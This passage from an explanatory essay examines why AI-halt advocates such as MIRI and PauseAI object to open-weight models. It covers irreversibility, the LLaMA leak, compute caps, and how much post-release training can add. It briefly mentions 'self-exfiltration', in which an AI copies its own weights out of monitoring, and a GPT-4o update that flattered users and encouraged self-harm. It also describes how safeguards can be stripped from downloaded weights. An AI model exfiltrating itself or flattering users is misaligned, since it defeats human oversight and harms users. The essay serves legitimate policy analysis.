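# Why advocates of an AI halt object to open-weight models

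## What is an open-weight model, and why can its release not be undone?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The download contains the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Well-known products such as ChatGPT and Claude instead run on computers that their makers control, and users reach them over the internet.

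Halt advocates want a binding stop or ceiling on the development of more capable general AI. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research non-profit, and the campaign group PauseAI, whose name refers to a temporary halt. When the law changes, a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts itself, but if it has published the weights, it can't change or withdraw the copies other people hold. Some halt advocates therefore think open release would weaken a halt.

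### One model from training to use

In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced a family of language models called LLaMA. The smallest is a convenient example because different people carried out different stages of its life cycle.

LLaMA is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the smallest LLaMA has 6.7 billion of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, explains that when the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt goes a little better.

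Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company trained the smallest LLaMA model on a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). The model learned to predict each token from the ones before it. For a leading model, this stage now takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a file, which for the smallest LLaMA is about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on a memory stick.

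After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions. Post-training changes the weights again to make the model useful. One form is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Another is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Meta released LLaMA without training it to follow instructions, and researchers at Stanford University soon fine-tuned the smallest version into a chatbot named Alpaca.

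Running a finished model is called inference. A program uses the weights to compute one token after another without changing them. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that does this on a user's own machine. Scaffolding is software around the model that also leaves the weights unchanged. It can give the model tools or a memory, feed results back in, or run several copies together. In a 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley mentioned that people were already using LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate the conversations, which takes a little scaffolding between the app and the model.

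Only the pretraining needed Meta's resources. Everyone else in this story needed the file.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines an open model as one whose weights are widely available, whether or not the developer also publishes code and data. The traditional software standard for "open source" is stricter, and many models called open source do not meet it. The weights matter most for a halt because they are the product of training, the expensive stage of development.

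### What a host can still do

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the powers that a developer keeps by hosting a model and loses over any copy that somebody downloads. The main powers are these.

| Power | Over a hosted model | Over a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Every request passes through the host's servers, where the host can log it and look for abuse | Requests can stay on the user's machine, and the developer receives nothing |
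| Rate limits | The host decides how much each customer may use | The user's hardware sets the only limit |
| Safety updates | The host changes one system and every user gets the change | Each holder chooses whether to install a new version |
| Revoking access | The host closes the account | The copy works without an account |
| Withdrawal | The host switches the model off for everyone | The developer can stop offering the file, and existing copies go on working |

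All five depend on the fact that the user of a hosted model has to go back to the host for every answer. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the host.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares a hosted model and an open-weight model, both released by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, its hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, has had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies they had already downloaded.

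A model can also start out available only through its developer's service and later become open-weight. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began serving its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Adam Hadley in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal from West Point. For those eleven days Moonshot had every power in the table, but it now has those powers only over its own service.

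Several arrangements fall between a fully private model and a fully public one. For instance, some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the company's own service without giving them the weights, so open-weight models are not the only ones that users can modify. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* (title shortened) draws the important line at whether the weights can be downloaded.

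Once a developer releases a model's weights, people can copy, alter, host and pass on the model without the developer seeing or influencing what they do, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

### Recall, safeguards and visibility

Writers often say only that open release is irreversible. They may mean that nobody can recall the copies, that nobody can rely on the safeguards staying in place, or that nobody can see how people use the model afterwards. The evidence for each of these claims is different.

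The claim that released weights cannot be recalled has the firmest support, and both sides of the dispute over open weights accept it. Bengio and colleagues write that once weights are public, nobody can carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Repositories such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which hinders casual users but does not stop a motivated person who saved the file or finds it on another site. Kapoor and colleagues think the evidence that open models add to the risk of misuse is mostly insufficient, but they agree that release is irreversible and note that users can pass weights directly to each other over peer-to-peer networks.

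Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, are separate from the model, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. Others are tendencies that the developer trained into the weights, which anyone with a copy can change. Casper and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently determined person with the weights can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can hope only to make this burdensome. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to try, and researchers are working on safeguards that survive tampering. Hosted models also have imperfect safeguards, but a host that discovers a failure can fix it for all users.

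How much anyone can see of an open-weight model's use depends on where it runs. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish inference on a user's own machine, on rented general-purpose cloud computers, and on services that specialise in hosting models. By default, the developer sees none of this use, but the specialised services know which models they run and could cooperate in some monitoring. Outsiders can see almost nothing of how people use a model small enough for a private computer. The larger the model, the fewer people can afford to run it at home, so more of its use is likely to pass through companies that a regulator could question.

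A halt depends more on being able to recall models and see what people do with them than on safeguards, which are the main concern in arguments about fraud or terrorism. Someone can still build on a capable model even if it refuses every dangerous request.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta originally planned to limit who could get LLaMA's weights. On 24 February 2023, it announced that it would offer them under a noncommercial licence to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, and would judge applications case by case.

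The arrangement lasted a week, until someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan on 3 March. The file then spread over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer network with no central server to shut down. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness (*Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*). Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said the model was now fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it.

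Meta tried to regain control of the weights. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove copies, and Hugging Face complied. Two weeks later it filed a copyright complaint with GitHub over a script that downloaded the model from another site, and GitHub complied the next day. By then llama.cpp had been out for ten days. The weights stayed in circulation despite both removals.

Stanford put its chatbot Alpaca online for the public, then took it down shortly afterwards because it gave false and troubling answers. Stanford could do this because it hosted the chatbot, but no one could withdraw the LLaMA weights that Alpaca was built on.

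The leak is thin evidence of harm. In their letter, the U.S. senators warned of spam, fraud and malware but conceded that the full scope of abuse remained to be seen. The leak is much better evidence about control. Meta had screened its users and bound them with a licence, but neither measure worked once one copy leaked. Licences on fully public models are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's later models for Chinese military purposes, which their licences prohibited.

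### What a compute cap or a licence reaches

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on the Monday after the leak that policy discussions were drifting towards controlling "the proliferation of models and also the computers" that train them. Models and computers are separate targets, and most proposals for a halt begin with the computers.

A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model. A common rule of thumb puts the training total at six operations per weight per token. The largest LLaMA has 65.2 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so:

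6 × (6.52 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Governments have set training-compute thresholds for milder purposes than a cap. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about eighteen times the figure for LLaMA. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Regulators like using compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to capability, and it becomes less reliable as better algorithms get more out of each operation. Toh and Jain add that such rules impose duties on developers but do little to determine who may obtain the finished model.

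A licensing regime requires official permission to train or release a model above some threshold. The day after writing to Zuckerberg, Hawley proposed requiring entities working on generative AI to obtain a licence, in *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*. Governments can also restrict the sale of the specialised chips that large training runs need. All these measures act on something identifiable, such as a company, a shipment of hardware or a data centre partway through a long computation.

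Copying a published model file involves no training, so it adds nothing to the total limited by a cap on training compute. Running the model doesn't count toward that total either. Inference takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 130 billion for the largest LLaMA. Fine-tuning does count as training, but the compute it needs shrinks with the data, so training on a thousandth as many tokens takes about a thousandth of the compute. A cap aimed at new frontier pretraining would allow it unless the drafters also counted the compute that went into the original model or set a separate limit for later training. How much scattered groups could still do depends on details like these, which MIRI has tried to settle in a draft treaty.

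Licensing has a similar gap. A ban on releasing models without a license can prevent future releases, but people who have already downloaded a model don't need to apply for anything. A government could also forbid them to keep or run it. That law would be fairly easy to enforce against repositories and cloud companies, but not against people with private copies.

Holders of old weights would still face limits. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building fully open AI search systems, considers what happens to an organisation that depends on other developers' open-weight releases when those releases stop. It can keep using its current model and improve it through further training. But it cannot easily rebuild the model with a different data mixture or design, because the original developer may never have published the necessary materials. The paper calls this position a "dead end", from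 which independent progress takes substantial effort.

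## Why do halt advocates say released weights defeat a pause?

Anyone with a model's old weights can keep training them, and halt advocates worry about how far that training could go. A halt could stop every large laboratory and still fail if people elsewhere could turn an old public model into a dangerous one. Parts of this argument appear in several documents, most of them from MIRI, but most do not include the claim that an open release makes a halt useless.

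### MIRI's advice on release

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public about the risks and benefits of widely available weights. MIRI (2024) replied that March. It asked for a rule that developers should publish weights only when they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm, but it did not ask for a halt.

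MIRI doubted that developers could often have such confidence, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training or rule a capability out afterwards. Testers learn only what current techniques can get out of a model. New prompting methods, scaffolding and fine-tuning had already extended what existing models could do in ways that were hard to predict, and publishing the weights lets many more people try such techniques. A model that its developer judged harmless on release may therefore exceed an acceptable level of risk later, when nobody can withdraw the weights.

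Fine-tuning also undermines assurances that a model lacks a particular ability. Suppose researchers could look inside a model and show that it could not find security flaws in software. MIRI thought this was beyond current science, but even if it were possible, the result would hold only for the weights they examined. Anyone with a copy could train it to find such flaws for a fraction of the original training cost.

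To test for misuse, MIRI proposed that evaluators, including outsiders, try to get dangerous help from a model using every feasible enhancement. It conceded that they might miss undiscovered techniques. Applied strictly, the demand for confidence would rule out almost any capable open model. MIRI did not apply it that strictly to the models of 2024, which it considered too weak to cause a catastrophe. It counted outside researchers' access to the weights as a reason to make those models more open.

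### From a rule about release to a halt

MIRI's later work connects release to a halt more directly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and use worldwide. One of their roughly 400 research questions is what level of AI proliferation would make an Off Switch infeasible. They also suggest possible tests for deciding which models should not spread, such as whether the world could still implement an Off Switch after somebody had open-sourced the model.

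Barnett and Scher ask whether releasing a model's weights can defeat a halt, but they do not answer the question. They give no capability level at which the Off Switch would stop working.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the treaty that MIRI would like to see. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues insist that a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system. If a system could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which the authors expect to require "more invasive measures".

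Halt advocates' warning covers any trained system, open or closed, but it matters more for open ones because a government enforcing a pause would have to reach everyone with a copy and enough hardware to run it.

MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft treaty explains that large training runs are not the only source of rapid gains. The draft therefore sets a separate, lower compute limit for post-training. It also restricts research into decentralised training, which spreads one run over many separate computers.

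### PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI (2024) wants all UN member states to sign a treaty pausing the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The pause would cover any system that had more than a trillion weights, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An international agency would have to approve both training runs and deployments, and it would allow deployment only of models without dangerous capabilities.

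The proposal has no separate rule for open weights. Publishing a model's weights presumably counts as deploying it, so it would need the agency's approval. But the agency could never usefully withdraw that approval.

PauseAI comes closer to this argument in its long-term policies. It expects training to become so cheap that someone could make a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests limiting the publication of algorithms that make training much more efficient. It also suggests limiting the publication of some runtime improvements (better ways to run a finished model), because they "could drastically change what can be done with existing models". It suggests that governments could enforce these limits much as they enforce bans on illegal pornography.

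PauseAI's remedy is to keep techniques for improving models secret. This could help even with models that are already public, which a ban on new releases could not, because people with old weights cannot use a technique they have never heard of. But the secrecy has to hold everywhere, since a published algorithm is at least as hard to recall as a published model.

ControlAI, a group that lobbies legislators in several countries, focuses on superintelligence. Its *Campaign Statement* calls many AI systems benign and asks for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, also calls for a prohibition. Anyone who turned a downloaded model into a superintelligence would break such a ban, just as a company would. But the proposed ban does not cover publishing the weights of a weaker model, so it lends little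 support to any particular policy on open weights.

### The argument in steps

Assembled from these texts, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Copies of released weights persist, whatever the developer or a government later decides.
2. People who hold a copy can make the model more capable.
3. They can do this outside the facilities that a halt licenses or monitors.
4. The gains can carry the model to the danger that the halt exists to prevent.
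5. Therefore a halt must restrict release beforehand.

The main danger in premise 4 is loss of human control. MIRI's submission describes one way this could happen, "self-exfiltration", in which an AI system copies its own weights to a place where nobody can monitor it. MIRI thought that the major developers might eventually learn to prevent this, but that smaller or less careful holders of a published model would be less likely to.

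Each step depends on a different question of fact or policy.

| Step | Question that tests it | Finding that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies persist | Can anyone recall or disable a released model? | A reliable way to make copies stop working |
| 2. Holders can improve them | How much more capable can a model become after its release? | Gains after release are small or soon level off |
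| 3. They can do it outside licensed facilities | Could small or scattered groups keep training a released model under a cap? | Useful gains need data centres that inspectors would find |
| 4. The gains can reach the danger | When would running a released model be enough to break a halt? Are closed frontier laboratories the greater danger? | Open models stay well below the dangerous level, or closed models reach it first |
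| 5. A halt must restrict release | Could safeguards or testing make a release compatible with a halt? What would a halt lose by restricting open weights? | Some releases are safe, or another measure works at lower cost |

Both sides accept Premise 1, including Microsoft (2026) in a letter defending open weights. MIRI mentions research into models that run only on particular hardware and models that resist fine-tuning on specified tasks. Such methods might one day create exceptions to the premise, but developers would have to apply them before releasing the weights.

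A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *We have no plan for preventing loss of control* gives an example for premise 2. Meta released the largest version of Llama 3 in July 2024, and developers later learned to make open models reason at length before answering. The commenter argues that Llama 3 would have become the most capable open-weight reasoning model if the Chinese company DeepSeek had not published R1, which was much cheaper to run. Testers in July 2024 could not have measured abilities that a later training method would bring out.

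The commenter therefore wants regulators to judge a release by its training compute and by how well the model predicts text, since the capabilities people can draw out of it will change. This is stricter than MIRI's approach, because a model could fail the test before anyone had found a dangerous ability in it. The example is one person's reasoning about what had become possible, and it does not measure how much the old model would have gained.

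Premises 2, 3 and 4 also have to be true of the same improvement. Inspectors have a good chance of catching a gain that takes a giant data centre, while one that a hobbyist can produce on a home computer may be too small to matter. The argument needs a gain that takes little enough computing power to escape the halt and is large enough to be dangerous. How large that is depends on how capable the model already is. In 2024 MIRI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about two years, while Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) puts the gap at around six months. The shorter the lag, the less a newly released model has to improve to become dangerous.

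Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if governments could not contain the danger after release without unacceptable drawbacks. They might try by controlling chips, research or the running of models.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Release defeats a halt" can mean that the halt achieves nothing, that it lasts for less time, or that governments have to enforce it more intrusively. A simple formula helps to separate these meanings, if one pretends that capability is a single number. Let C be a model's capability on release, G(t) the most that people outside licensed facilities can add within t years, and D the level at which the danger begins. The released model becomes dangerous when

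C + G(t) = D.

If this happens immediately, or too soon for anyone to use the time gained, releasing the weights defeats the halt outright. Barnett and Scher treat this as a possibility worth investigating. In its NTIA submission, MIRI supports part of this idea by warning that a harmless model may not stay harmless, but a model can exceed an "acceptable risk" threshold and still be far from making a worldwide halt pointless.

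A weaker claim is that release shortens the time a halt can remain effective. No halt based on a compute cap lasts forever without further measures, because better algorithms let people do more with less computation. Scher and colleagues infer from past trends that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. MIRI's 2024 submission put the halving time at about eight months, or a factor of about 2.8 a year. At the threefold rate, the requirement after five years would be 3⁵ = 243 times smaller, so a model that once needed 24,300 chips could be trained in the same time on 100 of the same chips.

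Both estimates concern training new models, so the time would run down even if nobody had ever published any weights. A released model shortens it only if improving that model would reach D faster than training a new one from scratch. That is plausible, since anyone who has the model can skip pretraining. MIRI's submission similarly argues that releases that include training data and source code could speed up incautious developers by giving them stronger models to build on and better methods. None of these texts estimates how many months or years a particular release would take off a halt.

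Halt advocates' own writing most clearly supports the claim that enforcement would be intrusive. Governments could perhaps keep G(t) small, but only by monitoring more people and more computers. Scher and colleagues make the same point about controlling inference, and PauseAI's proposed limits on publishing algorithms would extend enforcement from data centres to the exchange of ideas.

MIRI's treaty drafters write that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. A government that agreed would have to accept a shorter halt. The treaty restricts research partly to avoid that choice by slowing algorithmic improvement.

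### Why misuse is a separate argument

Many objections to open weights concern people who would use a model to commit fraud, attack computer systems or make biological weapons. These objections have nothing to do with a halt. In its submission, MIRI named such misuse as the main catastrophic risk from the systems of 2024. In a position on open-weight models published in July 2026, Anthropic raised the particular worry that capable models might help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while building defences takes years. It asks for rigorous testing before release and does not advocate a ban on open-weight models as a category.

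Unlike the misuse argument, the halt argument doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. A university group that improved a public model to cure a disease could still bring it closer to the dangerous level. The two arguments also concern different abilities. Skill in virology may be enough to make a model a weapons risk, but a halt is meant to stop the growth of general capability, especially the ability to do AI research. A model with no skill in virology could still be a useful starting point for someone trying to build a superintelligence.

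Evidence for one argument therefore often fails to support the other. A demonstration that an open model helps novices handle pathogens would be alarming, but it would not show that scattered groups can keep making the model smarter. A reply to one argument does not always answer the other, either. Microsoft's letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, to find and fix weaknesses. This is a serious answer to the worry about cybercrime, but it does little to reassure halt advocates, who consider defenders part of the problem if they make the models more capable.

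### Accepting the premises without wanting a halt

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, agree with much of what halt advocates say about open weights. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the release of weights irreversible and warn that it can create "capability overhang", in which improvements after release make a model much more capable than the initial safety tests showed. They also warn of the loss of safeguards and monitoring.

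They conclude from this that developers should weigh costs and benefits before each release, and that nobody should publish a model able to create weapons of mass destruction. They suggest an international red line against publishing the weights of AI systems with the skills of an expert virologist. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues likewise favour a tiered system in which developers earn more openness by demonstrating safety.

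Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium. They argue that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger one, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They would rely instead on deterrence, with states ready to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and on keeping chips and dangerous weights away from terrorists and rogue states. They say that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress". In a table of levels of control, they list open weights for everyone as low and a pause as high, and they recommend the medium level.

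They want laboratories secure enough to stop well-funded terrorists from stealing model weights, but consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states. They also think that publishing the weights of a model that could help make such weapons may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower. This makes sense if the main fear is terrorism. But a state that secretly keeps developing a stolen model is a central threat to a halt, and Scher and colleagues list covert state projects among the ways their treaty might fail.

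The two groups disagree mostly about whether rival states could verify a halt, and little about whether weights can spread or improve. MIRI's treaty tries to make verification possible by tracking chips and inspecting how their owners use them.

Some halt advocates reject the conclusion about release. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, November 2026) argues that stopping frontier AI development is necessary but does not require a ban on open weights. danielms, who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, mainly disputes premise 4, arguing that current open models are not capable enough, and cannot work for long enough, to start improving themselves, and that smaller laboratories lack the computing power to close the gap. The argument is about the models of late 2026, so anyone relying on it would have to check it again with each stronger release.

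## How much more capable can a model become after its release?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it, but those changes threaten a halt only if they add a lot of capability. Scott Alexander doubts that they do. At the end of *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan, in 2016, to be open. Critics then expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become a frontier laboratory. Alexander finds the present world less frightening because people who have an open-weight model "can use it but not improve upon it".

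Alexander's claim is wrong if read literally, since Stanford turned LLaMA into a chatbot within weeks of its release. Alexander presumably means that outsiders cannot improve a model enough to rival its makers. That depends on the size of the gains, which must be measured in a common unit to be compared.

### Measuring an improvement in pretraining compute

Suppose one technique raises a model's score on a maths test by ten points, and another raises its score on a coding test by five. The scores do not show which is the bigger improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting both into the extra pretraining that would have had the same effect. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain, and work it out in four steps:

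1. Pretrain a model with C FLOP, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance p.
2. Apply the improvement and measure the new performance p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ needed to pretrain a model that reaches p* without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Take a model that its developer pretrained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then published. Somebody improves it with a gain of 5. On the tasks measured, it now performs like a model pretrained with

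5 × (3 × 10²⁴) = 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Nobody carried out a training run close to that size. If the improvement took 1% of the compute used for the original pretraining, the total is 3.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP limit that PauseAI proposes. That limit would stop a company from pretraining the equivalent model but would not cover the improved one.

These gains apply to the tasks measured and may not extend to others. Access to a calculator makes a model better at arithmetic, whereas more pretraining makes it better at nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a model as useful overall as five times the pretraining would.

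The gain can also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore replaces the single number with a function, f(C), where a better training method using C/f(C) FLOP matches the older method using C FLOP. If f grows with C, a gain measured on a small model understates the gain for a large one. The paper is about pretraining methods, but improvements made after release have the same problem. For example, step-by-step prompting usually helps large models more than small ones.

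*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that larger training runs and better algorithms together raise the effective compute of frontier pretraining by more than ten times a year. A tenfold gain therefore equals a little less than one year of pretraining progress at that rate.

### Five ways to improve a finished model

Davidson and colleagues took fourteen techniques from published papers and, without running experiments of their own, looked for cases in which a smaller model with the technique beat a larger model without it. If the larger model had taken 20 times as much compute to train, the gain was at least 20. Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. The models dated from 2020 to 2023 and included GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement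 from reasoning models* applied the same measure to a newer technique.

The table gives one example of each main route. The figures for reasoning come from Epoch AI, and the rest come from Davidson and colleagues.

| Route | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | PaLM trained further on scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on hard maths | About 10% | Unchanged |
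| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | OpenAI's GPT-4o compared with o1 and o3 | About 10, with a range of 1 to 100 | Probably under 20% | Much higher, because the model writes more |
| Distillation | Orca, trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Scaffolding | A program that makes GPT-3.5 search among possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
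| More inference | 100 attempts per problem, with a second model choosing the best | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |

For the fine-tuning in the table, Google's researchers used 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, cleaned without removing the mathematical notation. Their model with 8 billion weights then beat the original PaLM, with 540 billion, on the hardest maths tests. Most fine-tuning takes far less compute than this. Fine-tuning Toolformer, a small model, to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar took about 0.1% as much compute as its pretraining. It beat GPT-3, which had taken 20 times as much compute to train, on facts, maths and dates. It also had a translation tool, but did not get significantly better at translation.

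Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually starts from problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning, and training reinforces the steps that led to correct answers. To measure the effect, Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models. Based on that curve, a non-reasoning model would need about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute to match o1's score on a test of PhD-level science questions.

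Epoch AI compared two Claude models and attributed roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking that followed. The two effects multiply, so each would contribute a factor of a little over 3 to a tenfold gain. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, so this technique helps more widely than most of those in the 2023 survey. The estimates are rough because Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

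Reasoning training at the frontier has also grown in scale. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. That strengthens the case that post-training matters, but weakens the assumption that it always takes very little compute. Whether scattered groups could get enough computers for large-scale post-training is a separate question.

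Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Orca, a model with 13 billion weights, roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of tests after training on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues point out that this method cannot improve the strongest model in existence, because it requires a better model to learn from. Under a halt, the best model that anyone could still query, open or closed, would set the limit on what distillation could achieve.

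Models can partly overcome that limit on tasks where a computer can check their work. In one experiment, models wrote coding puzzles and proposed solutions, a program ran the solutions, and the models trained on the ones that worked. This took about 0.04% of the pretraining compute. It improved results for the smallest model more than switching to a model with 22 times as much pretraining did, although the comparison models had not been fine-tuned for code.

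The scaffold in the table, a program called LATS, lets a model try several approaches, run the code it writes and review its failed attempts. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with simple prompts. The measure doesn't work for scaffolds that let a model browse the web or operate laboratory equipment, because no amount of pretraining would enable a model to do these things without a scaffold.

Extra inference lets a model make more attempts or think for longer. A coding model with 300 million weights, given a million attempts per problem, beat one with 9 billion weights that had a thousand attempts, a gain of over 100. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that such improvements scale much further with reasoning models, since users can often buy more capability by paying for more computation. They pay for this computation with every answer, whereas training is a one-time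 cost.

These figures probably overstate how much the techniques help. Researchers tend to choose tests on which their method does well. PaLM's largest version was also trained on too little data for its size, which made it easier for a small model to beat. Davidson and colleagues found a much smaller gain from step-by-step prompting when they repeated their estimate with newer models.

Multiplying the gains in the table together would also be a mistake. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when several techniques serve the same task, but had too little data to estimate how steep they are. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, tried to project the total and concluded that this would take new experiments.

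### Llama 3 and abilities that nobody could test

Vladimir Nesov, a regular LessWrong writer, wrote the comment there that treated the later improvement of the largest Llama 3 model as a reason to regulate releases by training compute. Nesov (2024) had already described the mechanism in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, shortly after OpenAI announced o1.

OpenAI had shown that a model at about the level of GPT-4 could learn to reason at length. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero had earlier learned board games without human examples. Nesov suggested that chatbots might soon be good enough to produce and label the training data for reasoning. Anybody could then cheaply repeat OpenAI's training on a public model, and that model might cross thresholds it had not come near in tests a few months earlier.

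Some of this happened quickly. In February 2025, Import AI (2025), the newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, covered a reasoning model made with only 1,000 training samples. It also reported that the start-up Prime Intellect had released 1.4 million worked examples in maths, coding and science, generated with DeepSeek's open-weight R1. Nesov says in his comment that fine-tuning on those 1,000 samples could turn Llama-3-405B, which has 405 billion weights, into a reasoning model.

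By a rough estimate, this would take little compute. Suppose each sample is 10,000 tokens long and the model goes through the set five times, for a total of 50 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the training takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. According to *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the model, so the extra training adds about three millionths of that. This estimate leaves out the compute needed to build a model that can write the samples.

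DeepSeek provided a partial test by distilling R1 into six smaller reasoning models based on Qwen and Llama, according to the R1 abstract quoted in *On DeepSeek's r1*. The largest has 70 billion weights, so Nesov's claim about Llama-3-405B is a plausible extrapolation.

Nesov also argued that once frontier models can do AI research, or survive and copy themselves without help, it will probably become possible to train older public models to do the same. Another commenter objected that a rule based on training compute came too late for Llama 3, and preferred a red line at the point where models can replicate on their own.

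Nesov's example is good evidence that a release test can miss a large later gain, but weaker evidence about what would happen during a halt. Llama 3 could learn to reason because OpenAI and DeepSeek had developed the methods and DeepSeek had published a capable teacher model. A halt would stop such laboratories from producing the next method or teacher. Nesov expected long reasoning to arrive soon even without o1, but through further scaling, which a halt would also forbid. People with old weights would then have to make the discoveries themselves or rely on research that the halt had failed to stop.

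Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer for gains that testers cannot foresee, which means applying protective measures before tests show that a model is dangerous. Nobody has established how large the buffer should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* faults one developer for promising to account for the uncertainty without saying how large its buffer is.

### Drawing out an ability or adding one

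If later training only brings out abilities the pretrained model already has, those abilities limit how capable it can become, and thorough testing might find that limit before release. There may be no such limit if training can add new abilities.

One way to tell the two apart is to give a model many attempts at the same problem. If it succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

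1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts looks incapable when tested once, but it has a 98% chance of solving the problem at least once in 400 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 90% makes the model far more useful, even though it could already solve the problem.

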